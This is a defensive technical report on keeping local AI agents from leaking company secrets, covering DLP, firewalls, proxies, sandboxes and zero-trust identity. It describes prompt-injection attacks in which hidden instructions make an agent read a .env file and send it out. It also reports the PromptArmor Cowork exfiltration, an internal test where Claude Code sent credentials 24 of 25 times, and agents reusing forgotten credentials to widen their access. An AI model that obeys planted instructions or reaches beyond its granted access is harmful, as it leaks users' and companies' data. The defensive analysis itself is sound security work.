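
A company can safely test its own DLP configuration by putting a made-up key in a .env file, asking the agent to read it, and then asking the agent to post it to a server the company controls. The DLP records should show which steps, if any, triggered a detection. The test should include both a direct file read and a shell command, because the DLP software may treat them differently.

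### What Purview covers

Purview's coverage of AI depends mainly on where the agent or application runs.

| Where the data goes | Coverage | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI websites in a browser | Endpoint DLP can warn or block on Windows | Chrome needs an extension |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Data classification and insider-risk features | No DLP |
| Claude Enterprise | Auditing | No DLP or sensitivity labels |
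| Agents on Microsoft's cloud PCs | Endpoint DLP | Doesn't cover agents on employees' laptops |
| Local agents | DLP announced in November 2026 | Preview probably from January 2027 |

The entries for ChatGPT and Claude come from Microsoft's *Map Purview capabilities to agent types*, which had no entry for local agents in June 2026. For Claude Enterprise, Microsoft recommends Defender for Cloud Apps or network controls instead. If an application has no DLP support, Microsoft advises customers to document the gap, rely mainly on detection and accept the remaining risk.

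McDowell's *Extending Purview Into Enterprise Claude and Enterprise ChatGPT* describes a connector that can bring records from both products into Purview but doesn't block anything. The records can help an investigator establish what an employee disclosed, but by then the AI provider already has the data.

Microsoft's documentation is confusing about whether DLP works on AI websites. According to Microsoft's *Understand how agents change your data security posture*, customers can't apply DLP to consumer services such as the ordinary version of ChatGPT. Elsewhere, Microsoft describes endpoint DLP policies that warn or block users who share sensitive information with third-party AI sites in a browser. The two statements probably differ because software on the laptop can stop an upload before it reaches the site, but Purview has no control inside the site. In Chrome, these endpoint policies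 require Microsoft's extension.

A separate preview feature applies DLP to network traffic to AI applications that the company doesn't manage. According to Devicebase, which republishes Microsoft's update notes, the feature covers only files. An agent sends a file's text inside a longer message, so the feature might not recognise it as a file transfer. Microsoft also applies endpoint DLP to agents on its cloud PCs, which are Windows machines in Microsoft's data centres. A company could move its riskiest agent work there if that work doesn't depend on files or tools on the employee's laptop.

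DLP is only beginning to cover local agents directly. On 17 November, Microsoft (2026) announced new features that discover local agents, contain them and protect sensitive data. Hoitingh (2026), in *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026*, lists DLP for local agents among the announcements and expects most of the new features to enter public preview in January 2027. He advises companies to decide now which agents they permit and which types of data must never leave through a prompt or tool call.

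Until then, a company with Purview shouldn't assume that its DLP policies cover what a local agent sends to a model. But a policy that stops an employee from copying sensitive files to a USB stick or a network share should normally stop a local agent too, because the agent works under the employee's account.

### Uber's check on prompts

A company can also check for secrets before a prompt reaches the agent. Uber tried this after its monitoring system found hundreds of serious credential exposures in 26 categories. Li and colleagues say employees had inadvertently shared these credentials outside the company's network. Uber's security staff worked with the teams that owned the credentials to replace them.

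The new check runs through hooks in Cursor and Claude Code. It uses patterns and entropy thresholds, much like the example above, and can block a prompt that seems to contain a secret. Across hundreds of thousands of sessions, it flagged 212 different strings, of which 206 were real credentials. That is a precision of 97.2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 94% to 99%.

This is a good result for a check that doesn't use a language model. Six false positives in at least 200,000 sessions would rarely interrupt Uber's developers, even if some of the strings caused more than one block. The check also runs before the prompt leaves the laptop.

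The precision figure doesn't reveal how many secrets the check missed. If it missed *M* credentials, the share it found is

206 / (206 + M).

It would have found 80% of the credentials if it had missed 50, but only about 20% if it had missed 800, and its precision would be 97.2% in both cases. Passwords that people make up are the most likely to get through, because they have no standard format and may not look random.

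Li and colleagues do not report how many secrets the check missed, and this would be hard to measure. The check flagged at most about one credential per thousand sessions, so an analyst who read 1,000 unflagged prompts might find nothing even if the check missed half of all secrets. Planting test credentials is easier, but it mainly measures how well the check detects the formats the tester thought to include. Uber could also see whether its hourly monitoring found credentials in prompts the check had allowed.

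The check would not stop the .env theft, because the secrets enter that session through a tool result, not the user's prompt. Running the same check on tool results would cover this case, but it would have to process far more text, including source code full of placeholders and test keys. Its precision would probably be lower than it was for prompts.

### Labels that agents must respect

Once a person or program has given a contract the sensitivity label "Confidential", any program that supports these labels can apply the company's rules to the contract without having to recognise the data again at each use.

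Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced that policies would stop Copilot, Microsoft's own assistant, from processing labelled Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever people store them, including on the laptop. Microsoft planned to start in mid-April 2026. Another company's agent may open the file and extract the text regardless of the label.

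Encryption makes a label harder to ignore. Microsoft lets Copilot Cowork, an agent in its office software, return data from an encrypted file only if the user has two rights: VIEW, to read the file, and EXTRACT, to copy content out of it. A company can therefore let employees read a document without letting the agent use its contents. An agent that doesn't support this encryption would normally find only unreadable data if it opened the file directly, but it might still capture the text from the screen while the employee had the document open.

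Labels are of little use for the .env file. A plain text file has no standard place to store a label, and encrypting the file would stop the project's program from reading its settings unless the developers changed the program.

In Agent 365, content that an agent creates doesn't inherit the labels of its sources. If an agent summarises a confidential contract, the summary starts without a label, and DLP has to recognise the summary as confidential by other means.

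### Tracking where data came from

Data lineage could solve the problem of lost labels. Lineage software records where a file came from and tracks it through copying, renaming and format conversion. If an employee copies figures from a confidential spreadsheet into a new document, the document can inherit the spreadsheet's restrictions even though its format and wording are different. Nightfall says its product gives investigators lineage information.

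Agents make data lineage less precise. Suppose an agent reads 20 files, one of them confidential, and then writes five new ones. Software on the laptop can record all these reads and writes, but the model that generates the new content may run in a provider's data centre. The laptop's records don't show which of the 20 files influenced each new one. A strict system would restrict all five, even if only one contained confidential information, while a more permissive system could leave that one unrestricted.

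In Chen and colleagues' experiment, runs without an attack left the same kind of trail between files as runs with one. A trail from a confidential file to the model provider would presumably be just as common in normal work as in an attack.

Lineage is therefore more useful for investigating a known leak than for blocking agents automatically. An investigator can use it to narrow down which sessions had access to the leaked data. Blocking by lineage would work better if employees used separate sessions for confidential work, because fewer harmless files would inherit the restrictions.

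### Keeping secrets off the laptop

The most reliable way to protect the secrets in the .env file is to store them elsewhere. Developers can keep them in a secrets manager, a service that gives a program a password or key when the program needs it. The .env file then contains only the secrets' names. An agent that follows the hidden instructions would still read and post the file, but the attacker would receive nothing usable.

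Data loss prevention for agents also protects against ordinary malware. Microsoft describes malware called s1ngularity that used AI command-line tools on its victims' machines to search for secrets. It leaked about 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files from 225 victims.

A secrets manager only partly solves the problem. If the employee has already signed in to it, the agent may be able to request the secret with the same login. An agent that can run the project's program may also be able to make the program print the secret. The attacker would have to anticipate one of these routes or persuade the agent to find one, which makes the attack harder.

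Short-lived credentials limit the remaining damage. If a key expires after 15 minutes, an attacker who finds it in a log the next day can't use it. An automated attack could still use it immediately, so the key should also give access to as little as possible. For a developer's laptop, a key that reaches only the test database would be a sensible default.

The work of moving secrets out of project files depends on the number of projects. A new project can use a secrets manager from the start, while an old one may have passwords in settings files, scripts and saved versions of the code. A pattern-and-entropy scan can help find them, but it can miss passwords that people made up themselves. The scan should also cover agents' saved sessions, because they can contain secrets that the agent read months ago. The company should replace any secret it finds, since deleting the file doesn't remove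 copies that a provider or an attacker may already have.

### What the model provider keeps

Unlike keys, customer records and source code are often things an agent needs to read to do its job. The company then has to rely partly on its contract with the model provider. The contract can set how long the provider may keep prompts and replies, whether it may train models on them, and which of its staff may read them.

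The retention period determines how much data a breach at the provider could expose. If the provider kept everything for 30 days, a company with 70 sessions each working day would have about 1,500 sessions on the provider's servers at any time. Some providers will agree not to keep business customers' prompts after answering them, usually with exceptions. The company should check whether the exceptions cover legal demands or investigations of misuse, and whether the terms apply to every feature its agents use.

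The contract has to cover the route the agent's requests actually take. If they go through a reseller or a relay, its operator may keep a copy under different terms. An employee who signs in with a personal account may be under consumer terms, even if the company has a strict contract with the same provider. A company can address this by fixing the model address in the agent's settings and allowing only company accounts there.

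Even a strict contract covers only step 6 of the .env theft, when the agent sends the secrets to the model. It does not bind the attacker who receives them at step 8.

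## Endpoint firewalls and limits on outgoing connections

At step 8 of the .env theft, the agent has to connect to the attacker's server. A firewall can block that connection even if the agent has encoded or reworded the secrets, because the block doesn't depend on what the data looks like. It is hard, however, to block this connection without also blocking the many that a developer's agent needs.

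### How a host firewall decides

A host firewall checks each new connection against a list of rules. A rule can specify the direction (incoming or outgoing), the program, the remote address and the port, which is a number that indicates the type of service. Encrypted web traffic normally uses port 443. When the agent posts the secrets, it makes an outgoing connection to port 443, as a browser does when it opens a news site.

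According to Microsoft's *Windows Firewall rules*, a rule that explicitly blocks a connection overrides any rule that allows it, and a rule that explicitly allows a connection overrides the default. A company that wants Python to reach only PyPI, the main index of Python packages, must therefore either block all outgoing connections by default and add allow rules for every program that needs one, or write a block rule that covers every address except PyPI's. If it blocked python.exe entirely and added an exception for PyPI, the block would override the exception.

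By default, Windows blocks incoming connections and allows outgoing ones. Microsoft recommends this for most companies because it makes applications easier to deploy. A company that blocks outgoing connections needs an inventory of its applications and a rule for each one that uses the network. Defender for Business, which Microsoft sells to smaller companies, also allows outgoing connections by default, wherever the laptop is. The options described in Apple's *Firewall security in macOS* all concern incoming traffic, so a company that wants to limit outgoing connections on Macs will generally need another product.

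The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that publishes recommended settings, also advises allowing outgoing connections. Its reason, which comes from Microsoft and is reproduced in Tenable's *CIS MS InTune for Windows 11 Level 1 BitLocker v1.0.0.audit*, is that users would otherwise face a large number of prompts about ordinary programs such as their browser. Another common argument, that an intruder who controls a computer can change its firewall rules anyway, is less convincing for a hijacked agent. The agent has only the employee's permissions, so it normally can't change the rules unless the employee is an administrator.

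### Why rules per program fit agents badly

In one session, a coding agent might start git to fetch code, npm or pip to install packages, and curl or PowerShell to test a web service. These are separate programs, and they all have legitimate uses for the network. The firewall applies its rules to the program that opens the connection, so a rule about claude.exe has no effect on a curl command that Claude Code starts. Blocking curl wouldn't help much, because the model can request a Python script instead, and blocking Python would stop pip from installing packages.

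Windows firewall rules also require the full path of each program and don't accept wildcards, so an agent that installs itself in each user's own folder needs a separate rule for each user. To avoid this, Microsoft lets companies tag chosen programs through their application control policy and then write firewall rules for the tag. These rules still can't distinguish an agent's Python script from other Python scripts.

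Program rules are more useful against an unapproved desktop agent with a known path. If the agent depends on a remote model, blocking its connections makes it useless. But an agent an employee installs through npm may run as node.exe, and a rule against node.exe would also stop much of a web developer's normal work.

### From addresses to domain names

A company could instead permit connections only to its code host, model provider and a few package indexes. The firewall would then need to recognise sites by name. According to *Defensive Technology* (2025), a post on the software developer's blog text/plain, Windows Firewall supported only rules about IP addresses for almost two decades. Many sites change their addresses regularly, so these rules soon go out of date.

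Windows now has a feature called dynamic keywords that accepts domain names. Microsoft describes how it works:

1. An administrator writes a rule for a name such as pypi.org.
2. A program on the laptop looks up that name in DNS.
3. Defender's network protection reads the answer and adds the address to the rule.
4. The firewall applies the rule to connections to that address.

The feature requires Microsoft's antivirus, and DNS over HTTPS, which encrypts the lookups, must be off. It may not work with proxies, some VPN configurations or addresses that the laptop has already stored. Because of a small race between steps 3 and 4, a program that connects before the firewall has updated its rule will fail the first time. Most programs try again, so the user rarely notices.

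A firewall rule for a domain name still matches traffic by IP address, which is a problem when sites on a content-delivery network share an address. If pypi.org shares an address with 1,000 other sites, a rule that permits PyPI also permits the other 1,000. Blocking a model provider on a shared address could make unrelated sites unreachable. Shared addresses also limit discovery tools that use the DNS cache to identify a connection.

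Some filters read the site's name from the connection, because programs have traditionally sent it unencrypted before encryption begins. Encrypted Client Hello, now a published standard, hides that name. Canale and Soulis point out that a visible DNS lookup or server address can still reveal the site. If the program also encrypts its DNS lookups and the site is on a shared network, the filter has little information left to identify the site.

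### Local models and virtual machines

An agent and a model on the same laptop communicate over the loopback address, which a computer uses to connect to itself, so limits on outgoing connections don't affect their exchange. A firewall can still stop step 8, because that tool call contacts an outside server.

WSL 2, the Linux virtual machine in Windows, has its own network stack. In the developer forum thread *I can't block or set Firewall rules for WSL2 VMs*, a user found that rules blocking all outgoing traffic had no effect on traffic from WSL 2. Since Windows 11 version 22H2, the Hyper-V firewall can filter this traffic. Microsoft says that Windows copies firewall rules from group policy to the Hyper-V firewall if nobody has configured the Hyper-V firewall through an MDM service.

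The Hyper-V firewall applies its rules to WSL as a whole, so a company can limit where WSL connects but can't set different rules for git and Python inside it. By default, the firewall also allows loopback traffic between Windows and WSL, so an agent inside WSL may be able to use a model or database running on Windows. A company that relies on the firewall should test a blocked address from inside WSL as well as from Windows.

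### Proxies that decrypt traffic

A proxy is a program that makes connections on behalf of other programs. When a program asks the proxy for a site by name, the proxy can check that name against a list of permitted domains. Shared addresses and Encrypted Client Hello cause fewer problems because the proxy doesn't have to infer the name from an address.

Without decryption, the proxy can identify the site the program requested but can't read what the program sends there. A decrypting proxy presents its own certificate in place of the site's. The program accepts this certificate if the company has set the laptop to trust the authority that issued it. The proxy then reads the request, applies its rules and sends the request to the real site over a second encrypted connection.

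A proxy that decrypts traffic can apply narrower rules. In Docker's sandboxes for agents, for example, a rule can match the path and method of a web request, so a company can permit part of a service. According to *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI's agent Codex has a "limited" network mode that permits only the methods meant for reading. That would stop an ordinary upload, although a request to read a page can still carry a small amount of data in its address. The proxy can also pass the decrypted text to DLP software.

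Claude Code has an experimental decryption option that can keep secrets from the commands the agent runs. With this feature, which Anthropic calls masking, the command receives a placeholder instead of the real key, and the proxy inserts the real key only when the request goes to a permitted site. If a hijacked agent's command sent the placeholder to another server, the attacker would receive nothing useful. On macOS, the sandbox blocks access to masked files, so tools that need them stop working.

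Masking protects only the credentials someone has listed, and only from commands run inside the sandbox. Claude Code's built-in tool for reading files runs outside the sandbox, so the agent could still read the real .env file unless a separate permission rule blocks it.

Decryption can also break tools. Some programs keep their own list of trusted certificate authorities and reject the proxy's certificate until someone configures them to accept it. The proxy also becomes a sensitive program because it handles passwords and company data in readable form.

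### Sandboxes whose only exit is a proxy

A program can often ignore a proxy and connect directly, but a sandbox can prevent this by removing every other route to the network. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox puts each command in a separate network environment whose only outside connection is through the proxy. On macOS, the operating system blocks connections to anything but the proxy. The limit therefore applies to git, Python, curl and any other program the command starts, which solves the main problem with program rules.

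Makers of local agents have built such limits into their products, but the defaults differ.

| Agent | Network access for commands by default | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Open, because the sandbox is off | Built-in web and file tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside the sandbox |
| Codex | None | Turning on network access opens everything unless the domain proxy is also on |
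| Cursor | None in the sandbox | Some commands run outside the sandbox if the user approves |

Claude Code's sandbox doesn't run on native Windows, so Windows users need WSL 2 or a container. When the sandbox is on, its list of permitted domains starts empty. The agent prompts the user when a command needs a new domain. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the domain instead.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains the Codex exception. One setting gives commands network access, and a separate setting sends their traffic through a proxy with a domain list. If a developer turns on only the first, commands have unrestricted network access. The proxy also blocks the laptop's own address and private networks by default, which keeps a hijacked agent away from internal services.

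Cursor has a similar default for private addresses. Cursor's announcement of domain controls said that administrators can set domain lists for the whole organisation. An administrator's list of permitted domains replaces the lists in users' and projects' settings, according to Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*.

Prompts about new domains are a weak safeguard if users approve them automatically. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This suggests that many people don't study each prompt, but most of the requests were presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't show how often users would approve a malicious one. Anthropic found that its sandbox reduced the number of prompts by 84%, because commands within its limits could run without asking.

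A company can remove the decision from the user. Claude Code's managed settings can turn the sandbox on, refuse to start the agent without it, and block every domain that isn't on the administrator's list. By default, Claude Code can offer to retry a command outside the sandbox when the sandbox causes an error, but another setting prevents this. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes a similar exclusive list for Codex.

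A virtual machine gives stronger separation because it has its own operating system. Anthropic runs code from Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work, in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has shared. Local MCP servers originally ran in the virtual machine too, but Anthropic moved them onto the laptop because some had to communicate with other programs on it. The virtual machine therefore doesn't limit their connections.

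Anthropic confirms that the same separation keeps EDR out of Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but the company acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

### The .env theft under three policies

Suppose a company is choosing between three policies for its developers:

- **Open web access.** Any program on the laptop may connect to any website.
- **Permitted domains.** The laptop may connect only to the model provider, the company's code host, the package indexes and a list of documentation sites.
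- **Sandbox with a filtering proxy.** The whole agent, including its file tools and MCP servers, runs in a container or virtual machine. Its only exit is a proxy with the same list of domains, while the employee's other programs have open web access.

| Event | Open web access | Permitted domains | Sandbox with a filtering proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3: the agent fetches the page | Allowed | Allowed if the site is on the list | Allowed if the site is on the list |
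| Step 5: the agent opens .env | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if the file is in a shared folder |
| Step 6: the secrets go to the model provider | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Step 8: the secrets go to the attacker's own server | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Effect on daily work | None | Limits the employee's browser too | Interferes with some of the agent's tools |

A policy of open web access stops the theft of secrets only if the attacker's server is already on a blocklist. The other two policies stop secrets from reaching any server that isn't on an allowlist, provided the company enforces the list properly. A firewall rule that allows an approved server's address might also let the agent reach the attacker's server if the two share that address.

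The attack could fail at step 3 if the documentation site isn't on the list, but then the developer's legitimate question would also go unanswered. A longer list makes unanswered questions less likely but gives attackers more sites where they could hide instructions.

A test at Anthropic gives some evidence that a company shouldn't rely on the model to refuse at step 8. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like ordinary work but told the agent to read cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. The researchers ran the prompt 25 times, and the agent sent the credentials 24 times. The instructions came from the user rather than a web page, so the result doesn't give a success rate for the .env theft. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and outgoing connections would have stopped the attack it tested,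 but it doesn't report rerunning the prompt with those limits in place.

A domain allowlist causes the most disruption when it covers the whole laptop. Developers often visit new sites to look up errors, and a package's installer may download files from an unlisted host. If the company exempts the browser, it also exempts any agent that controls the browser.

Even for one project, a list of allowed destinations takes work to compile. Cursor's sample for a web application has seven entries for package indexes, container images and Google's services. If the list is incomplete, a blocked connection can look like a bug in the program. In the Cursor forum thread *Sandbox Network access*, a reply to one user explains that the sandbox blocks outside services such as Google Fonts by default.

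A sandbox leaves the browser alone but causes different problems. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code lists several:

- Most database drivers and plain SSH can't connect, even to a permitted host, because they don't use the proxy.
- Docker, which runs programs in containers, doesn't work.
- Commands can't by default reach a test server that the developer has started elsewhere on the laptop.
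- On macOS, some cloud and GitHub command-line tools may reject valid certificates.

The usual fix is to let the affected command run outside the sandbox, where it has the employee's full access. This can undo much of the protection. If the company exempts a test script in the project folder, a hijacked agent could edit the script and then run it with that same access. Administrators should exempt as few commands as possible and review any that run files the agent can change.

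For most companies, the third policy seems the best choice for agents that read outside content. It blocks transfers to the attacker's own server without restricting the employee's browsing. Claude Code's built-in sandbox is easier to adopt but covers only commands, so the company also needs to set permission rules for the agent's web tool and decide how to handle each MCP server. Zed, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, says that "a disabled sandbox is not a very effective sandbox." A very strict list may protect less than a moderately strict one if developers find ways to avoid it.

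OpenAI (2026) says that its policy for its own staff allows Codex to reach expected destinations, blocks some known unwanted ones and requires approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar domain. The company also logs what the proxy blocks and uses those records to adjust the rules.

### When a permitted site accepts data from anyone

If a site on the allowlist lets anyone open an account and store data, an attacker can use it instead of their own server. The firewall and the proxy both allow the transfer because the agent is connecting to a permitted domain, but the data goes to the attacker's account.

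Claude Cowork had this weakness at launch. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of it, the security company PromptArmor published a demonstration of an attack, The Decoder reported. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions, which the agent followed, sending other files from the folder to an attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork had to contact Anthropic to work, so Anthropic's service was on the permitted list.

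According to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026), a researcher had already reported the weakness in Claude Code in October 2025, and PromptArmor said Anthropic had acknowledged the report without fixing the problem. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic first responded to the Cowork disclosure by acknowledging the risk and saying it would update the virtual machine.

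Anthropic later wrote in a fuller account that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." Its proxy had checked only the destination of requests. The company has since added a decrypting proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts requests to Anthropic only if they carry the credential issued to that machine. It had to make this check on the laptop because its servers couldn't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

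The fix covers Anthropic's service but not other sites on a company's list. Pluto Security, a security vendor, reports that Cowork's default list on business plans includes GitHub and two package indexes, all of which accept uploads from the public. Cursor's sample list permits every Google service under googleapis.com, including cloud storage that anyone can rent. Cursor's rules ignore the path in a web address, so they can't limit an agent to the company's own projects on such a site.

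Anthropic now treats each permitted domain as permission to use every function available there. A company can narrow that permission by copying approved packages to an internal server that agents can read from but not write to, so they don't need the public indexes. For a code host, a decrypting proxy with path rules could permit only the company's own repositories. Where neither is practical, the company can remove the site from the agent's list and let the developer transfer data to and from it by hand.

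## Zero-trust access when an agent acts as the user

Zero-trust access governs what an agent can do on the company's own systems, such as reading a customer file or changing a live server, while a firewall controls which sites the agent can contact. The company's systems usually can't distinguish an employee's requests from those of an agent on the employee's laptop, so the agent gets the same access as the employee.

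### How a zero-trust decision works

Rose and colleagues describe a model in which the subject requesting a resource is a combination of a user, an application and a device. A policy decision point evaluates the request, and an enforcement point applies the decision.

According to NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), the decision can take into account the requester's identity and role, the device's health, the sensitivity of the resource, the user's location and whether the user is behaving as usual. In short,

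decision = f(u, a, d, r, c),

where *u* is the user, *a* the application, *d* the state of the device, *r* the resource and the action requested, and *c* the context.

Zero trust aims to decide whether to allow access on every request, but users don't have to sign in every time. Rose and colleagues accept a check that happened "sometime recently", as long as access to one resource doesn't automatically give access to another. After a sign-in, the user's program typically receives an access token, a piece of text that it attaches to later requests as proof.

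### The same request from an employee and an agent

Suppose that a developer needs a file of customer orders from the company's cloud storage:

1. At nine o'clock, the developer signs in with a password and a code from their phone. The policy decision point also confirms that the laptop is encrypted and up to date.
2. The developer's command-line tool receives a token that lasts eight hours and saves it on the laptop.
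3. At eleven, the developer types a command to download the file. The tool attaches the token, and the enforcement point allows the download.
4. Five minutes later, a hijacked agent runs the same command, and the tool attaches the same token.

| Input | Request by the employee | Request by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| User | The developer's account | The developer's account |
| Application | The command-line tool | The command-line tool |
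| Device | A company laptop that passed its checks | The same laptop |
| Resource | The file of customer orders | The same file |
| Context | Working hours, usual location | The same, though requests may come faster |
| Decision | Allow | Allow |

If all the inputs are the same, *f* must give the same answer. Rose and colleagues include the application in the subject, so a policy could in principle treat agents differently from users. But in both cases, the command-line tool is the application that contacts the storage service.

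The context might reveal that an agent is acting, because people rarely download 500 files in a minute. But an agent doing legitimate work might do the same, so a rule about speed would detect agents whether or not they had been hijacked.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that an agent with the user's local account can impersonate the user and act with very broad access. This also undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who carried out an action. The developer could truthfully deny downloading the file, even though the storage service's records would link the download to their account.

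### A separate identity for the agent

NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the user or system that operates it. A policy could then let the developer open the customer file but refuse the agent. The company could also disable the agent without locking out the developer.

Many companies that answered a NIST request for information on agent security asked for verifiable agent credentials, limited permissions and fast revocation. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Twilio, Cloudflare and Ericsson among them. Some of these companies sell identity services and would benefit from such requirements, but NIST, which doesn't sell them, reaches much the same conclusion.

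SPIFFE, a framework that gives running programs cryptographic credentials, is one way to issue such identities. SPIRE, the software that implements it, checks properties of a program, such as its account and file path, before issuing a credential. This check works well on servers, where administrators decide what runs. On a laptop, a home-made agent may appear only as python.exe, so SPIRE would have as much trouble identifying it as discovery tools do.

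Giving the agent a separate identity also doesn't stop it from using the employee's. If a company system refuses the agent's own credential, the agent may be able to repeat the request with the employee's saved login. This can happen without an attacker. NIST warns that agents pursuing a goal may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. The company therefore has to keep the employee's credentials out of the agent's reach, for example by running the agent in a container.

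### Tokens that identify both user and agent

If a request carried only the agent's identity, the company might not know whom the agent was working for. A delegated token identifies both. OAuth 2.0, a standard that online services use to give other programs limited access, has an extension called token exchange that can do this:

1. The employee signs in and authorises the agent.
2. The agent program sends a token from that sign-in to an authorisation server, together with its own credential.
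3. The server checks both and issues a new token, with the employee as the subject and the agent as the actor.
4. The agent attaches the new token to its request, and the resource checks what each of them may do.

Let *U* be the set of actions the employee may take, *A* the actions the agent may take and *S* the actions the token covers. The resource should allow only the actions in all three sets,

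U ∩ A ∩ S.

Suppose the employee may read and delete support tickets, and the agent may read and comment on them. If the token covers only reading, the agent can only read. An attacker who hijacks the agent gets the same limited access, unless other credentials are available. But the resource has to check the agent's permissions as well as the employee's. A resource that reads only the token's subject field would treat it as an ordinary employee token.

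The token doesn't show why the agent is requesting the data. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists how an agent might convey its intent as an open question. A commenter on NIST's August post went further and argued that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access. This fairly describes the limits of access control, though restricting an agent's reach still reduces the damage it can do.

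WorkOS, which sells identity software, says delegation becomes harder when one agent starts a second that calls a third. Infosys adds that an agent may act for several people within a single task. Transaction Tokens, a specification in development, is meant to carry authorisation along a chain of agents and narrow it at each handover. The white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* concludes that today's frameworks handle simple cases, and it lists delegated authority among the long-term questions.

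A company with ordinary coding assistants probably doesn't have to wait for an answer. An assistant may start helper agents, but the company can treat the assistant and its helpers as one agent if they all run inside the same program and use the same token.

### Narrow scopes and short lifetimes

A token's scope is the set of actions it allows. Ordinary OAuth scopes can be broad, so permission to read files may cover every file the user can open. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program request narrower permission, such as reading one folder.

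It's hard to choose the right access rights in advance because the agent decides what to do as it works. Fixing a bug might require only the source code, or also the logs from a live server. Booth and colleagues ask how to define least privilege, meaning only the rights a task needs, when the agent's actions aren't fully predictable. A company can start with read access to the current project and add rights on request, but each request interrupts the developer.

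An access token stolen at a random moment has, on average, half its lifetime left, which is four hours for an eight-hour token and seven and a half minutes for a 15-minute one. Many programs also keep a refresh token, which they use to get new access tokens. If a program saves both in the same file, a thief who copies the file gets both, and the access token's short lifetime gives little protection.

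Most tokens work for anyone who holds them. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), another OAuth extension, ties a token to a private key that the program uses to sign each request. A thief who has only the token can't produce the signature. A hijacked agent on the laptop might still use the token, because the program that holds the key is on the same machine.

### What common resources support

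Support for these measures varies by resource. The table describes typical arrangements.

| Resource | Agent's own identity | Narrowest practical access | Lifetime | Identifies user and agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's cloud | A role created for the agent | Chosen actions on single files | From 15 minutes | If the company records the user's name with the role |
| GitHub | A registered app | Chosen repositories and permissions | One to eight hours | Yes, when the app acts for a user |
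| Remote MCP server | A registered OAuth client | Whatever scopes the server defines | Depends on the server | Depends on the server |
| Local MCP server | Usually none | Whatever its saved key allows | Often no expiry | Usually no |
| Database | A separate account | Reading chosen tables | Often no expiry | Usually no |

GitHub already applies part of the formula above. When an app acts for a user, it can do only what both the app and the user have permission to do.

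Local MCP servers are the weak point on a laptop. MCP uses OAuth to authorise access to remote servers, but a local server usually takes its credentials from the settings used to start it. These credentials are often long-lived keys, and an agent that can read the settings file can read them. A company can keep the keys off the laptop by offering a remote version of the same server.

### One cloud account or one storage bucket

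The desktop assistant in Shteinberg's example inherits one Amazon cloud account's access to resources, including storage buckets, an encryption key, virtual machines and an AI agent that runs in the cloud. Shteinberg doesn't list the actions the account may take.

Suppose the account has full rights over 20 buckets of 5,000 files each and eight virtual machines. The company wants the assistant to answer questions about sales reports, which are all in one bucket. An administrator creates a role that can only list and read the files in that bucket, and the assistant gets a one-hour token for this role.

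| Resource | With the employee's account | With the read-only token |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Read, change or delete 100,000 files | Read 5,000 files |
| Encryption key | Encrypt and decrypt data | Decrypt files from the one bucket, if they use this key |
| Virtual machines | Stop or delete eight machines | Nothing |
| Cloud AI agent | Run or change it | Nothing |

A hijacked assistant could still read all 5,000 reports and send them elsewhere, so the token gives the company little protection if these are its most sensitive files. But it does prevent the assistant from deleting data or shutting down a server, whether because of an attack or a mistake. It also keeps the assistant out of virtual machines, which often have permissions of their own that it could use.

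These gains disappear if the employee's original login is still available to the assistant. An agent's total reach is the union of what each available credential opens,

R(k₁) ∪ R(k₂) ∪ … ∪ R(kₙ),

where R(kᵢ) is the set of actions that credential *i* permits. Adding a narrow token to this list can't make the union smaller. The company has to remove the broad credential, for example by letting a program outside the agent's container request the narrow token and pass only that token in.

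Removing broad credentials is more work than issuing narrow ones, because the employee may need the broad ones for other tasks. Exposure maps can help a company decide which accounts to start with.

### What a stolen secret opens

Zero trust doesn't prevent the .env theft, because neither the local file nor the attacker's server is behind an enforcement point. How much it limits the damage depends on the kind of secret.

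| Secret in the .env file | What the attacker can do from another computer |
|---|---|
| Password for a database behind an enforcement point | Nothing directly, because the computer fails the device check |
| Long-lived key to the company's cloud account | Anything the key permits, unless the company has added other conditions |
| Key to an outside service, such as a payment provider | Anything the key permits, because the company's access policy doesn't apply there |
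| Token tied to a private key stored elsewhere | Nothing without the private key |

The device check blocks an attacker who tries to use the database password from an outside device. But an attacker who can still instruct the agent could have it query the database from the employee's laptop, which passes the check. The company should therefore stop the agent as well as replace the password.

### Least privilege on the laptop

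Removing administrator rights from employees' everyday accounts protects the other controls. An agent without these rights normally can't turn off EDR, change the firewall or remove hooks from protected settings. It can still read the employee's files and use their saved logins, so this measure doesn't stop the .env theft. Developers who occasionally need administrator rights can get them for a short time, preferably with a password or security key that the agent can't use.

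Running the agent under a separate account on the laptop goes further. The operating system can then keep the agent out of the employee's personal folders and saved logins. The two accounts must share the project folder, however, which usually contains the .env file. The company could deny the agent's account access to that file, but then the agent couldn't run programs that need the settings in it. A second settings file with test credentials would solve this for most development work.

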